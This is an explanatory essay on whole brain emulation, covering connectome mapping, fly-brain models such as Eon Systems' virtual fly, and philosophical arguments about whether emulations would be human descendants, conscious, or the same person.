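# Whole brain emulations as successors that think as we do

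## What a brain emulation is and how far the science has come

Whole brain emulation, often called mind uploading in popular writing, is a proposed technique for copying a particular brain into a computer. The copy would run the same internal processes as the original brain and therefore behave as that brain would. Nobody has emulated a human brain. Neuroscientists have so far worked on worms, fish larvae, fruit flies and small blocks of mouse and human cortex, so most claims about emulated people come from argument, economic reasoning and attitude surveys.

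Emulations are part of a wider debate about what might follow humanity. A *successor* is any kind of being that takes over the leading role in running the world from biological humans, whether or not anyone approves. It is a *descendant* if people have reason to regard it as their own continuation, as they regard their children's generation, and a *replacement* if they don't. Most current discussion of artificial successors concerns *learned AI systems*, whose abilities come from training on data or reward rather than from copying a brain; large language models are the main present example. An emulation would think more like a person than any other artificial successor would, so it offers a way to test how much that similarity matters. This raises the questions of why anyone would accept emulations as descendants but reject learned AI systems, when both are software that could displace biological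 people, and whether emulations that took over would stay humanlike once they had to compete.

### Emulation and simulation

The method goes back to a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then at the University of Oxford, which described how one might scan a brain, build a model from the scan and run it. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the work since then and kept the roadmap's central distinction between simulation and emulation. In the report's usage, a *simulation* matches a system's outputs but may not reproduce the internal processes that cause them. An *emulation* also reproduces those processes, at a chosen level of biophysical detail.

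A large language model trained on one person's diary can learn the statistical patterns of the text and imitate the diarist's style and opinions convincingly. But if a user asks about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model will most likely make up something plausible, because the text doesn't contain the answer. An emulation of the diarist's brain would either retrieve the memory from its stored trace or report that it had none. A diary contains far less information than it would take to specify the state of the writer's brain, so many different brains could have produced the same pages.

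Preserving Hope's *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, an essay from a newsletter on brain preservation, gives a more familiar example of emulation. A laptop can run an old Nintendo 64 game by reproducing the logic of the console's processor, memory and graphics hardware, so the game behaves correctly even in situations nobody tested beforehand. A weather simulation, by contrast, only coarsely approximates the atmosphere, so it forecasts next week tolerably well but goes wrong further out.

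A brain is harder to emulate than a console. Engineers can find out exactly how a console works and know which of its physical details they can ignore, but nobody knows this for a brain. Besides neurons and the synapses through which they signal, a faithful model may need to include glial cells (the brain's non-neuronal cells), hormones, the chemicals that change how whole circuits respond, or the direct electrical junctions between some cells. Zanichelli and colleagues treat the choice of what to include as an empirical question, to be settled by building models and seeing where they fail. Until then, a model can count as an emulation at one level of detail and still behave wrongly because that level was too coarse.

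They do set a floor, which they call a minimal brain emulation. On the report's companion website, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) give the requirements in plain words. The model must:

- cover approximately all of the brain's neurons;
- follow an accurate map of the connections, down to single synapses;
- include a diversity of cell types;
- represent each neuron as at least a "point neuron", a unit that fires but has no spatial shape;
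- run at the timescale on which neurons fire.

On the website, "whole brain" means at least 95 per cent of the neurons, but the report itself sets the threshold at 90 per cent. A model that meets the minimum requirements is only a candidate; how closely it matches the living brain is measured separately. The five requirements also leave out plasticity, the lasting change in connections through which brains learn, so a model could satisfy them all and be unable to form a new memory. In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, Maximilian Schons, one of the report's authors, argues that any viable emulation must also change its wiring with activity and include some non-neuronal cells and modulatory systems such as hormones. He writes that no existing model has everything on his list.

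### From a living brain to a running model

Researchers first record neural activity while the animal is alive. Electrodes inserted in the brain pick up spikes, the brief electrical pulses by which neurons signal, from hundreds or thousands of cells with millisecond precision. Calcium imaging, in which active neurons fluoresce under a microscope, can cover up to about a million cells in mouse cortex, but it often takes only 1 to 30 readings a second and misses individual spikes in many kinds of neuron. With optogenetics, researchers can also switch chosen neurons on or off with light and observe the effects downstream, which helps them identify causes as well as correlations. They need these data first to tune the model and later to check it.

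The next step, imaging the brain, destroys it. Technicians fix the tissue chemically, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick and photograph every slice with an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron through thousands of images, and people then correct the places where it has fused two neurons or broken one in half. The finished wiring diagram is called a *connectome*. Proofreading takes up much of the labour. The first version of FlyWire, the 2024 map of a female fruit fly's brain, took 33 person-years of it (Mineault 2026, *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*). Electron microscopes capture little of the chemistry that determines how strongly a synapse acts. A newer technique, expansion microscopy, swells the tissue until an ordinary light microscope can resolve synapses, and it preserves molecular labels that electron microscopy loses.

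A connectome does not compute anything until someone adds rules for how the neurons behave. The simplest worked example is a model of the whole fly brain that Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024. Each neuron in it accumulates input, leaks some of it away, fires when the total reaches a threshold, and resets. The strength of the connection from one neuron to another is

strength = W × s × n

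where *n* is the number of synapses between the two cells, *s* is +1 if the first neuron excites its targets and −1 if it inhibits them, and *W* is a single constant for the entire brain. Only *n* comes straight from the wiring map. Machine learning predicted *s* from the microscope images, and the modellers found *W* by trial and error. Thresholds and time constants are the same for every neuron, because nobody can measure them cell by cell.

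Even so, when the researchers switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread through the network and reached MN9, the motor neuron that extends the fly's proboscis for feeding. They then tested the model's predictions by activating the same neurons in living flies. Some predictions held and others failed, according to *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* ("Can a brain be run from a map of its connections?"), a 2026 article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука. Wiring alone evidently carries a good deal of information about function, at least in flies, whose brains differ little from one individual to the next. Mineault points out that learning drives much more of the function in the mammalian cortex, so a result about flies may not carry over to people.

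Last, the model needs a body and an environment. Sensory input has to drive the right neurons, and the model's output has to move a robot or a virtual animal. Researchers can then compare the model's behaviour with the original's, and a mismatch means that the map, the recordings or the neuron model is missing something.

For a human brain, the first step in this sequence is the least feasible. Physical limits will probably prevent researchers from recording every neuron in a living mammal for the foreseeable future, but they can image fixed tissue for as long as they need. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore propose to learn in small animals how structure determines function, and then apply that knowledge to scans of larger brains. The LessWrong post *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* similarly separates the task of scanning a particular brain, which resembles reading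 the weights of an artificial neural network, from the task of finding out how neurons function in general, which researchers can learn from other brains. Everything individual about an emulated person would have to come from the scan. If the visible structure of a dead brain only loosely determines its former activity, the result might be a working human mind that differs from the person it was supposed to copy.

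### What researchers have mapped and recorded

Most of the figures below come from Zanichelli and colleagues, whose report appeared in September 2025.

| Species | Neurons in the brain or nervous system | Wiring mapped to the synapse | Largest simultaneous recordings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *C. elegans* (worm) | about 300 | whole nervous system, about ten datasets | roughly 50% of neurons |
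| Zebrafish larva | about 100,000 | whole brain imaged, proofreading under way | about 80% of the brain |
| Adult fruit fly | about 140,000 | complete for both sexes | tens of thousands of neurons |
| Mouse | about 70 million | 1 mm³ of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain | about 1 million neurons of the cortex |
| Human | about 86 billion | about 1 mm³ of temporal cortex, 0.00007% of the brain | very small regions, in clinical settings |

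The maps of even the small mammalian samples are unfinished. The mouse block contains about 120,000 neurons, and software has detected 523 million synapses in it, but people have proofread only a small fraction of the cells. In the human block, they have fully proofread 104 neurons out of some 16,000 cells. Nobody has yet recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once while resolving single cells and single spikes. The zebrafish and worm figures in the last column come from slow imaging in sessions of minutes to hours, often with the animal's head clamped in place.

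Cost once looked like the decisive obstacle to mapping brains, but it has become less of one. The original worm connectome cost an estimated $16,500 per neuron, while recent zebrafish projects cost roughly $100. At $100 per neuron, mapping the mouse brain's 70 million neurons would still cost $7 billion, and the human brain's 86 billion would cost $8.6 trillion. In 2023 a report for the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that a mouse connectome would take up to 17 years and require $7–21 billion for human proofreading alone. Schons, writing for Asimov Press, now thinks five years and $100 million could be enough, based on expansion microscopy, protein "barcodes" that give each neuron its own colour, and an automated proofreading tool from Google. At his rate of about $1.40 per neuron, a human brain would cost some $120 billion, which a large state or a few very large companies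 could afford. However, that rate is a projection from methods that nobody has yet used on a whole mouse brain.

Computing power is a smaller problem than one might expect. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a model of the human brain built from simple neurons would need about 10 exaflops, or ten billion billion operations a second, and one to three petabytes of memory. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China ran a model with all 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors. It simulated five minutes of brain activity in about ten hours, or 1/120 of real speed. The team had no connectome, so they extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain, which was far too coarse to show cells. They gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, between a fifth and a tenth of the real number. The run showed that computers can handle a network of this size, but it could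 not copy anyone's mind because almost nothing below the level of brain regions was measured.

### The Eon Systems fly

In March 2026 a start-up called Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks around a sandpit, stops to clean its antennae and eats a piece of banana, while dots representing its brain flicker alongside. Its chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote on X that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*.

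The company's technical account, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. The team connected two models that other groups had already published: the 2024 brain model by Shiu, who now works at Eon, and NeuroMechFly, a physics model of a fly's body with 87 joints. The two run in a loop. Sugar under a virtual leg activates the brain model's taste neurons, and virtual dust activates touch neurons on the antennae. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds, and the software then turns the activity of a few output neurons into commands. One type of neuron sets the forward speed, two others steer, and MN9 triggers feeding. Controllers inside the body model convert each command into joint movements, which change what the fly senses in the next cycle.

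Those controllers produce most of the movement a viewer sees. Their makers had already trained them to imitate walking flies, so the brain model does not coordinate the six legs. In a living fly, the legs are coordinated by about 15,000 neurons in the ventral nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord, and the demonstration contains none of them. A real fly also has over a thousand descending neurons, which carry commands from brain to body. Eon uses a few, and the team chose by hand how strongly each should affect the movement. They call the activity in the visual system "decorative" because it has little influence on what the virtual fly does, and they acknowledge that hunger, learning and hormones are largely missing. The 95 per cent accuracy figure in Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* is for the 2024 brain model, which had no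 body.

Preserving Hope concludes that someone could replace the connectome with a three-line script (groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk) and the video would look much the same. The brain model may well be doing something meaningful, but the video can't show whether it is.

A group at the University of Washington made a similar point by experiment. *The digital sphinx* connected the connectome of the worm *C. elegans*, which has no legs, to a virtual fly body through an artificial neural network, then trained that network by reinforcement learning until the body walked like a fly. A biologically absurd brain produced convincing behaviour because the trained network compensated for the mismatch. Reviewers for the journal *eLife* welcomed the warning but found gaps in the work. The group suggested that a randomly wired network would have worked equally well, but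 had not tested one. Worms also crawl with a rhythmic wave, so the worm circuit may have supplied a rhythm that was useful for walking. And the setup differs from Eon's, which relied on ready-made controllers and hand-picked settings. The experiment therefore shows that lifelike movement does not prove a brain model is faithful, but it does not settle how good Eon's model is.

Andregg replied to the critics that uploading comes in degrees. He is partly right, since the demonstration's brain model nearly meets the minimum requirements for an emulation. It covers nearly all the brain's neurons, follows a real connectome and simulates spikes. It is weakest on cell types, because all its neurons share the same settings. But Shiu's model already came this close in 2024, before Eon gave it a body, and nobody called it an upload then. Shiu also co-authored the 2025 report that defines the minimum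 requirements, and the report discloses his equity in Eon.

### Since March 2026

The largest advance since then is a better map. On 3 September 2026 an international team published the connectome of a male fly's entire central nervous system, with more than 166,000 neurons, according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*. A preprint had been circulating since 2025. The brain and nerve cord come from the same animal, according to Janelia Research Campus' *Male CNS Connectome*, so modellers can now follow a signal from the senses through the brain to the neurons that move the legs. Eon had to replace that stretch of wiring with trained controllers. The team plans to map the zebrafish larva and *Danionella*, another small fish, next.

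Within days, hobbyists had posted clips of "fly brains" playing the video games Doom and Beat Saber. Mineault, a neuroscientist, looked for the code behind the clips and found that most did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The hobbyist who made the Beat Saber clip acknowledged overtraining the system on one song, and it fails on others. Some projects trained a flexible controller on top of the connectome. Much as in the worm experiment, that controller could have learned the task with almost any network underneath. Mineault judges that running a complete sensorimotor loop through an intact connectome is still a research problem.

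Estimates of how long the rest will take vary widely. Schons, in the Asimov Press essay, thinks emulations of flies or fish larvae could arrive within years and considers a human emulation likely within the next few decades. According to Preserving Hope, much of the fly neuroscience community had thought that even a fly was probably decades away, because researchers still have to measure how thousands of cell types turn inputs into outputs, through one delicate experiment after another. Both could be right about the mapping, where costs are falling quickly, and still disagree about how much of a brain's function can be inferred from its structure. Either way, learned AI will probably reach human level before brain emulation does. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that prediction markets and models based on computing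 power put human-level general AI in the 2030s, though the latest large expert survey it reviews has a median of 2047.

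## Why an emulation is the extreme case of a successor that thinks as we do

*Cognitive continuity* is the degree to which a successor's thinking is organised like human thinking. In people, perception, memory, emotion, motivation and reasoning belong to a single mind and constantly affect one another. Fear strengthens the memory of an event, hunger interrupts a calculation, and a bad mood affects how someone judges a stranger. A successor has high cognitive continuity if its mind works in roughly this way, whatever it remembers or wants.

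A faithful emulation would share more than mental organisation with the person it copies. It would also have that person's memories and values, which are the content of the mind, and it would originate in that person's brain. Organisation, content and origin don't always occur together. Two strangers have minds with the same organisation but different memories. Someone with severe amnesia loses much of the content but keeps the organisation and origin. A memoir preserves some of its author's memories and values in an object that doesn't think.

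Designers could also aim for humanlike behaviour in an artificial successor without giving it a human origin or a human organisation of thought. The philosophers Lavazza and Vilaça proposed in 2024 that, if Earth became uninhabitable for carbon-based life, people might create silicon successors with humanlike cognition. They set uploading aside as too difficult and would instead instruct an AI system to have typical human behavioural dispositions. Such a successor would not originate in any particular person, and its thought might not be organised like a human's, since very different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour.

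### From a child to a system trained by reward

Here are seven possible successors, roughly in order of how much they share with people today.

| Successor | Organisation of thought | Memories and values | Origin in a particular person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A child | human | no inherited memories; some values, through upbringing | two parents, but a copy of neither mind |
| A faithful emulation | human | the original's, as they stood at the scan | yes |
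| An edited emulation | human, except where someone has altered it | partly the original's | yes |
| A coarse emulation fitted partly to behaviour | human in outline, with guessed details | uncertain | yes, with gaps |
| A model trained on one person's records | a language model's | whatever the records contain | only through what the person wrote or said |
| A general language model | a language model's | fragments from a vast number of writers | no |
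| A system trained by reward alone | whatever earned the reward | none, except through the choice of reward | no |

Children are the standard case of descendants. An emulation would resemble its original far more closely than a daughter resembles her mother, because a daughter inherits none of her mother's memories and may reject many of her values. Parents still regard their children as continuations of themselves, so a descendant need not share many of its ancestors' memories or values.

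*Editing* is deliberately altering an emulation's model so that it thinks, feels or wants differently. Removing a fear of spiders changes a little of the mind's content, while removing grief or boredom changes how the mind works. In a coarse emulation, the changes are unintended. Where the scan leaves the neurons' settings undetermined, a modeller might adjust them until the emulation acts as the person did. Many combinations of settings would achieve this, and some would produce the person's behaviour through different mental processes.

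A heavily edited emulation could be further from our minds than a coarse but unedited one, so it isn't obvious that edited emulations rank above coarse ones. Zanichelli and colleagues grade brain models on seven separate scales. There is no agreed way to weigh a better score for wiring, say, against a worse one for plasticity, so even two unedited emulations may have no definite order.

A model trained on one person's records lacks a human organisation of thought, and so far it recovers surprisingly little of the individual. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave a language model each participant's answers to more than 500 questions, then compared the model's answers with that person's in 19 new studies. Their accuracy measure gives a score of 0.833 when the person answers 5 on a seven-point scale and the model answers 6.

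| Information given to the model | Average accuracy | Average correlation with the person's answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All of the person's answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographic facts only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model; random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The correlations show that the records carried some individual information, but the gain in accuracy over 14 demographic facts was too small to distinguish from chance. An earlier study based on two-hour interviews reported better results, with predictions 85 per cent as accurate as people are at reproducing their own answers. Peng and colleagues note that the earlier study's data are not public and that the interviews may have covered some of the same ground as the test questions.

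More text does not reliably help either. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, gave four language models people's Facebook posts and had the models fill in a 60-item personality questionnaire as each person would. The models' answers were not consistently more accurate with the posts than without them, and longer extracts did not steadily reduce the error. The models also tended to do worse on people with unusually high or low scores, where an individual likeness would show most clearly. The models tested included GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, which newer systems have overtaken, so a current model might do better. But even a perfect score would show only that the model's outputs match the person's, which is what a simulation provides.

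On present evidence, a model of one person ranks barely above a general language model in cognitive continuity. The boundary between such models and coarse emulations may also blur. In *3. Uploading*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, Roger Dearnaley imagines an upload that is a network like a language model, trained on people in general, tuned to one individual, and perhaps made to match some patterns of that person's neural firing. He considers the technical details unimportant because his subject is how society should treat a being with human desires. But they matter for cognitive continuity, since such a network might share a person's desires while thinking quite differently.

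The bottom of the table is also open to dispute. A general language model has absorbed far more human content than a program that learns a game purely by playing against itself, which has absorbed none. But if engineers trained a robot by reward alone and it developed drives, lasting memories and something like fear, its mind might be organised more like an animal's, and so more like ours, than a language model's is.

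### The argument from cognitive continuity

Despite these disputes, a faithful emulation is clearly the artificial successor with the most in common with people, and this gives rise to a simple argument:

1. The greater a successor's cognitive continuity with people, the stronger its claim to be a descendant.
2. A faithful emulation has as much cognitive continuity as an artificial mind can have.
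3. Nothing else that matters counts against it.

Therefore, if any artificial successor is a descendant, a faithful emulation is.

The conclusion is conditional, so people who think that no artificial successor could be a descendant can accept it. It also implies that if even a faithful emulation would be a mere replacement, so would every learned AI system. Claim (3) is stronger than necessary, because the conclusion follows as long as nothing counts more heavily against emulations than against other artificial successors.

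Koene (2011), a neuroscientist who promotes brain emulation, defends a view close to (1). He argues that people have more interest in the survival of their patterns of mind than in that of their DNA sequences. Although thinking evolved because it helped genes survive, people who think care about many other things. His argument explains why someone might value a successor with no human genes, but it doesn't establish that a successor's claim always gets stronger the more it resembles us.

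The case for (2) rests on the difference between copying a brain and engineering a mind. Robin Hanson, an economist who calls human emulations "ems", observes in *Ems Give Longer Human Legacy* that software engineers can borrow from the brain only the features they understand. A sufficiently detailed scan would also copy the features that nobody understands. An engineer might in principle build an equally humanlike mind from scratch, but would first have to know how human minds work.

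### A tyrant's emulation

Dearnaley argues that a human mind does not automatically share the values of other humans, and he uses Joseph Stalin as an example. If Stalin were the first person to be faithfully emulated, the emulation would have complete cognitive continuity with human beings, but few people would want it to run the world. Dearnaley says that having human desires is very different from caring about other people's desires. Most people have a conscience and some sense of fairness, but they still want things for themselves. He expects uploads that can enhance themselves to compete until one dominates the rest, so even most uploads would lose.

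This is a serious objection to putting emulations in charge, but a weaker one to (1). Stalin had human ancestors and human children, and nobody thinks a generation ceases to descend from its parents because it includes a tyrant. So cognitive continuity can support a claim to descent without supporting one to power. But a successor by definition holds power, so anyone deciding whether to welcome one also has to ask about its character.

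Copying makes the tyrant a harder case. If Stalin's emulation filled the world with copies of itself, each copy would think as humans do, but all of them would begin with one man's memories and values. A human generation contains billions of different minds. Scott Alexander writes in *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) that he would more readily accept AI successors that were clearly many distinct individuals. Cognitive continuity describes a single mind, so a population can be unlike humanity even if every member has a human mind. (1) is therefore plausible only when the successors being compared are about equally varied.

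A tyranny might keep emulations thinking as we do for much longer than a free society would, but that would hardly make them better successors. In *Will Tech Help Totalitarians?*, Hanson reports Holden Karnofsky's worry that governments controlling the virtual environments of digital people could keep power for tens of billions of years. The environment could reset itself whenever society began to change in certain ways.

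An emulation may not inherit the guilt of the person it copies. In *A Response*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1987) imagines that he commits a crime and that a machine then makes an exact replica of him, called Backup. A judge sentences Backup to life in prison because he has Parfit's character and apparent memories. Backup protests that he didn't exist when Parfit committed the crime, and Parfit expects most people to agree with Backup. If they are right, the tyrant's emulation is innocent of the tyrant's murders, however closely it resembles him. We could still call it a descendant, since children don't inherit their parents' guilt. Whether it would be the same person as the tyrant is a separate question.

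### After the scan

An emulation is most like its original at the moment of the scan. If it can learn, its memories and opinions start to change at once, much as the original's would have. Shulman notes in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that people could copy emulations cheaply and that the copies would then diverge. Ordinary learning changes the content of an emulation's thought but not its organisation. Editing and competition could change the organisation as well.

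The operators could keep the emulation's content fixed by disabling its capacity to learn, or by restarting it from the original scan every morning. But any such method would make the mind less human, because human minds learn. An emulation that couldn't form lasting memories would already have lost part of the organisation it was meant to preserve.

Hanson accepts that the likeness won't last forever but argues that it would last longer if emulations came first. He compares people today to an older Microsoft engineer in 1990 who hoped to influence the software of 2016. That engineer should have wanted Microsoft's frameworks to survive, because programmers working within them would keep more of his designs. Similarly, if emulations arrive before ordinary software has taken most jobs, businesses will rely on human minds for longer and adapt their systems to those minds. Emulations would also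 learn to take emulated brains apart and reuse the pieces, so later software would inherit more from us.

"Longer" here means more doublings of the world economy. In a separate reply to a reviewer of his book *The Age of Em*, Hanson says the age of ems might last only a year or two by the calendar. The prediction also depends on which technology reaches human level first, and that now looks likely to be learned AI.

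So (2) can be true of an emulation at one time and false later. A faithful emulation begins with as much cognitive continuity as any artificial mind could have, but after enough changes it might have less than a learned system that its designers deliberately made more humanlike. Anyone who uses the argument to justify handing over the future has to show that emulations would remain humanlike, or that it wouldn't matter if they didn't.

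### Copies, speed and the missing body

An emulation could think exactly as a person does and still differ from one in important ways. In Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?*, a response to Hanson's book, Seth Baum stresses that emulations can be copied and sped up, which could turn one uploaded brain into a vast population of very fast thinkers. Hanson expects biological people to live on income from investments in the emulation economy, but Baum thinks the emulations would find a way to take that income, and that without some form of welfare biological people would die out.

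Dearnaley adds that emulations could make backups of themselves, merge with similar copies and exchange information far faster than people can talk. To stop anyone from multiplying their political power, he suggests that all copies of a person share one vote and one set of rights. Such a rule might work for elections, but it wouldn't stop copies from outcompeting biological workers.

Speed also makes the problem of change more urgent. An emulation running a thousand times faster than a brain would live through a thousand years in one calendar year, or 40 generations of 25 years. By the time biological people had begun to adjust to the emulations, the emulations' culture might already be unrecognisable.

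These are good reasons to fear displacement by emulations, so they count against (3) as it stands. But they don't favor learned AI systems over emulations, because those systems are also easy to copy, can run fast and lack human bodies. The comparative conclusion therefore still holds.

The missing body could matter in two ways. If moods and appetites depend on signals from the gut, heart and glands, an emulation without a good simulation of those signals will think differently, which lowers its cognitive continuity. Even if engineers simulate the body well enough, the emulation still lacks flesh and a biological line of descent. Someone who believes that descendants must be biological offspring will therefore reject it, but must also reject every other artificial successor.

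Dearnaley thinks engineers might eventually build a learned AI that wants only what is good for people, whereas every emulation would start with human self-interest. Selflessness is a reason to trust an AI with power, but it doesn't strengthen the AI's claim to be our descendant, because parents don't regard their children as any less theirs for pursuing their own interests. If it did, a learned AI could have a stronger claim than an emulation, and the argument would fail.

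### Finding out what people object to

The argument is useful even to people who reject its conclusion. A faithful emulation thinks as a person does, so anyone who still objects to it must be objecting to something other than how it thinks. For example, apart from a worry that different hardware might produce different emotions, the objections in Baum's essay concern whether uploads would be conscious, who would get the income, and new dangers, such as all uploads being concentrated in a few cities that bombs could destroy. Making the uploads' reasoning more human would not resolve any of these.

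Alexander makes a similar objection with a different argument. He imagines a fleet of conscious aliens, with hopes of their own, coming to kill humanity and take Earth's resources. He thinks people would be right to resist, however advanced the aliens were, because everyone has a right to life, liberty and property. People would be right to resist for the same reason if the fleet were crewed by perfect emulations of our neighbours.

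In *Why I am not a successionist*, Nina Panickssery rejects the idea that people should choose an AI successor because it would be better than they are. But she also imagines someone uploading her and her family and simulating their lives, and those of their descendants, at enormous speed. If the uploads were accurate and the simulation had no errors, she would accept those descendants repopulating the world. So her objection to AI successors can't be that they run on computers.

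Her answer doesn't show what she does value. The uploads in her example have human minds, her family's memories and an origin in actual people. To find out which of these matters, one would have to ask about successors with only some of them, such as emulations of strangers or the silicon minds that Lavazza and Vilaça propose. A refusal is informative only if the person has accepted that the emulation is faithful. Many people who reject uploading may doubt that the copy would think like the original, in which case they are objecting to how it thinks.

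### Many small changes

Suppose that an emulation goes through a series of versions, each of which keeps 99 per cent of the previous version's traits. If the losses fall at random and no trait ever returns, the share of the original's traits that remains after *n* versions is

0.99ⁿ

About half of the original would remain after 69 versions, 37 per cent after 100 and 5 per cent after 300, even though every version would find its predecessor almost identical to itself. Producing 300 versions would take three centuries at one a year, but less than six years at one a week.

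Real minds aren't lists of equally important traits, so the numbers only illustrate how small losses compound. The operators could limit the loss by protecting half the traits from any change, which would leave about 52 per cent after 300 versions. Someone would have to keep comparing new versions with the original, because each one would always look close to the version before it.

Parfit developed terms for such cases in his 1971 article *Personal Identity*. Two stages of a life are psychologically *connected* if there are direct links between them, as when someone remembers an experience, carries out an earlier intention or still shows the same characteristic. They are psychologically *continuous* if overlapping chains of such links join them, even if no single link joins them directly. This differs from cognitive continuity, which depends on likeness. Version 300 would be continuous with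 the original in Parfit's sense even if it had none of the original's memories and a quite different way of thinking.

Parfit imagines beings with everlasting bodies whose memories fade and whose characters slowly change. They could call themselves immortal, but a listener would learn very little from the word "I" about what the speaker had in common with the being who had the same body long ago. Parfit suggests that they speak of "future selves" while direct connections remain, and of "descendant selves" once they are linked only by a chain of such connections. Parfit (1973) compares connections to family relationships, which can be more or less close. In the 1971 article he suspects that connectedness matters more than continuity in survival, though he admits that he hasn't fully argued for this in our own case. If he is right, an unbroken chain of versions doesn't give us much reason to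 care about the last one.

Parfit's spectrum cases show why a series of small changes might turn a descendant into a replacement even if no single small change could. In the Physical Spectrum, surgeons replace some proportion of a person's cells with exact duplicates, anywhere from none to all. The person who wakes up is always exactly like the original. Parfit holds that in the middle of the range it is an empty question whether this is the same person or a replica, because once we know how many cells the surgeons replaced, there is nothing more to know. It can be an empty question in the same way whether a revived club is the old one.

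In a further range of cases, the Combined Spectrum, the new cells are not duplicates. The more of them the surgeons put in, the more the patient resembles Greta Garbo in body and mind, until at the far end there is only a replica of Garbo. Each operation differs trivially from the next, yet the person at the far end is plainly not the original patient. Small differences can therefore add up to a large one without any single step making the change. Successive versions of an emulation could likewise stop resembling us without any one of them being the first to count as a replacement.

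The comparison isn't exact, because Parfit's spectra are ranges of alternative operations on one person, whereas each version of an emulation produces the next, as parents produce children. Biological descendants can lose all likeness to their ancestors and still be descendants. People descend from fish, through generations that each closely resembled the last. If emulations descend from us in the same way, version 300 would be our descendant however strange it had become.

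But descent alone doesn't give people a reason to regard a successor as their own continuation. Humans and tapeworms descend from the same remote ancestors, and that gave those ancestors no reason to welcome the arrival of either.

In *To Beat Aliens We Must Become Aliens*, Hanson asks whether each age would have wanted to prevent the next, a question he put to his Twitter followers in four polls. By about two to one, they thought foragers' values would have led them to prevent farming, and farmers' values to prevent industry. Majorities thought primates would not have prevented humans, and people of the industrial era would not prevent an age of ems. The polls were informal and limited to Hanson's followers, who had to guess what primates would have valued. But they do show that people can be glad of a change while believing their own ancestors would have stopped it.

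People also seem to identify more readily with what came before them than with what comes after. Hanson remarks that only about half of people who imagine stepping into a *Star Trek* transporter think they will be the person who steps out, while nearly everyone who imagines stepping out thinks they were the person who stepped in. If so, distant versions of an emulation might sincerely claim us as their ancestors even when we could no longer recognise them as our descendants. Their sense of kinship might not last either, since Hanson concedes that with enough change emulations could come to see biological humans much as we see animals.

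## Whether an emulation would be conscious and whether it would be the same person

Cognitive continuity concerns how a mind works, so it doesn't tell us whether an emulation would be conscious or whether it would be the same person who was scanned. Someone who hopes to live on as an emulation needs both to be true, but one could be true without the other. A molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a living woman would presumably be conscious, yet she would still die if someone killed her and spared the duplicate. The philosopher David Chalmers therefore treats the two questions separately in *The Singularity* (2010).

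In Thomas Nagel's phrase, a being is conscious if there is something it is like to be that being. It probably feels like something to be a bat and like nothing to be a stone.

### Replacing a brain neuron by neuron

Nobody knows how brain activity gives rise to experience, so theorists disagree about what else could have it. Biological theorists hold that only living things can be conscious. Functionalists hold that consciousness depends on a system's causal organisation, whatever the system is made of. Chalmers sides with the functionalists. He admits that nobody can explain how silicon could be conscious, but points out that the same is true of neurons.

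His main argument imagines tiny machines entering a brain. One attaches itself to a neuron, learns how that neuron responds and what it connects to, and then takes its place. The machines continue until no neurons are left. The argument has six steps:

1. Each replacement responds to every input just as the neuron did, so the rest of the brain carries on as before.
2. The person's behaviour therefore never changes. If she said she was conscious before the first replacement, she will say so after the last.
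3. Her consciousness must vanish at a single replacement, fade over many, or stay throughout.
4. It is very unlikely to vanish at a single replacement. We could divide the fatal step into ten smaller ones and ask again, until her whole experience either faded gradually or depended on one neuron or part of a neuron.
5. It is also unlikely to fade. Halfway through, she might see only in black and white, yet she would go on describing colours correctly and believing that nothing had changed.
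6. So it stays throughout, and the finished artificial brain is conscious.

Chalmers concludes that consciousness is an *organisational invariant*, meaning that systems with the same causal organisation have the same experiences. A simulated computer computes because being a computer is an organisational invariant, but a simulated rainstorm does not make the computer running it wet, because wetness is not.

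The weakest step is (5). In his 2025 article *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Anil Seth reports the philosopher Ned Block's reply that the argument begs the question. If experience depends on what the brain is made of, it will change as the material changes, and the person need not notice, because experience can change without the person experiencing the change. People can miss large changes in what they see, but they usually spot them once they know where to look. The woman in the thought experiment, by contrast, could check her colour vision every day for the rest of her life and never discover the loss. That is hard to believe but not contradictory, and Chalmers accepts that it is logically possible.

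He also predicts that partial replacement would convince most people, because they would see friends and relatives go through it and behave normally. He is probably right that people would be convinced, but by (2) the friends and relatives would behave normally whether or not they still felt anything, so we couldn't tell from their behaviour whether they did.

### Integrated information theory

Integrated information theory (IIT), proposed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, implies that an emulation on an ordinary computer would feel almost nothing. The theory identifies consciousness with a system's physical causal structure, meaning how its parts affect one another. A quantity called Φ (phi) measures how far the whole exceeds its parts, and even inactive units contribute to it. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes three networks of three units each that carry out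 the same function but differ in Φ because their units are connected differently.

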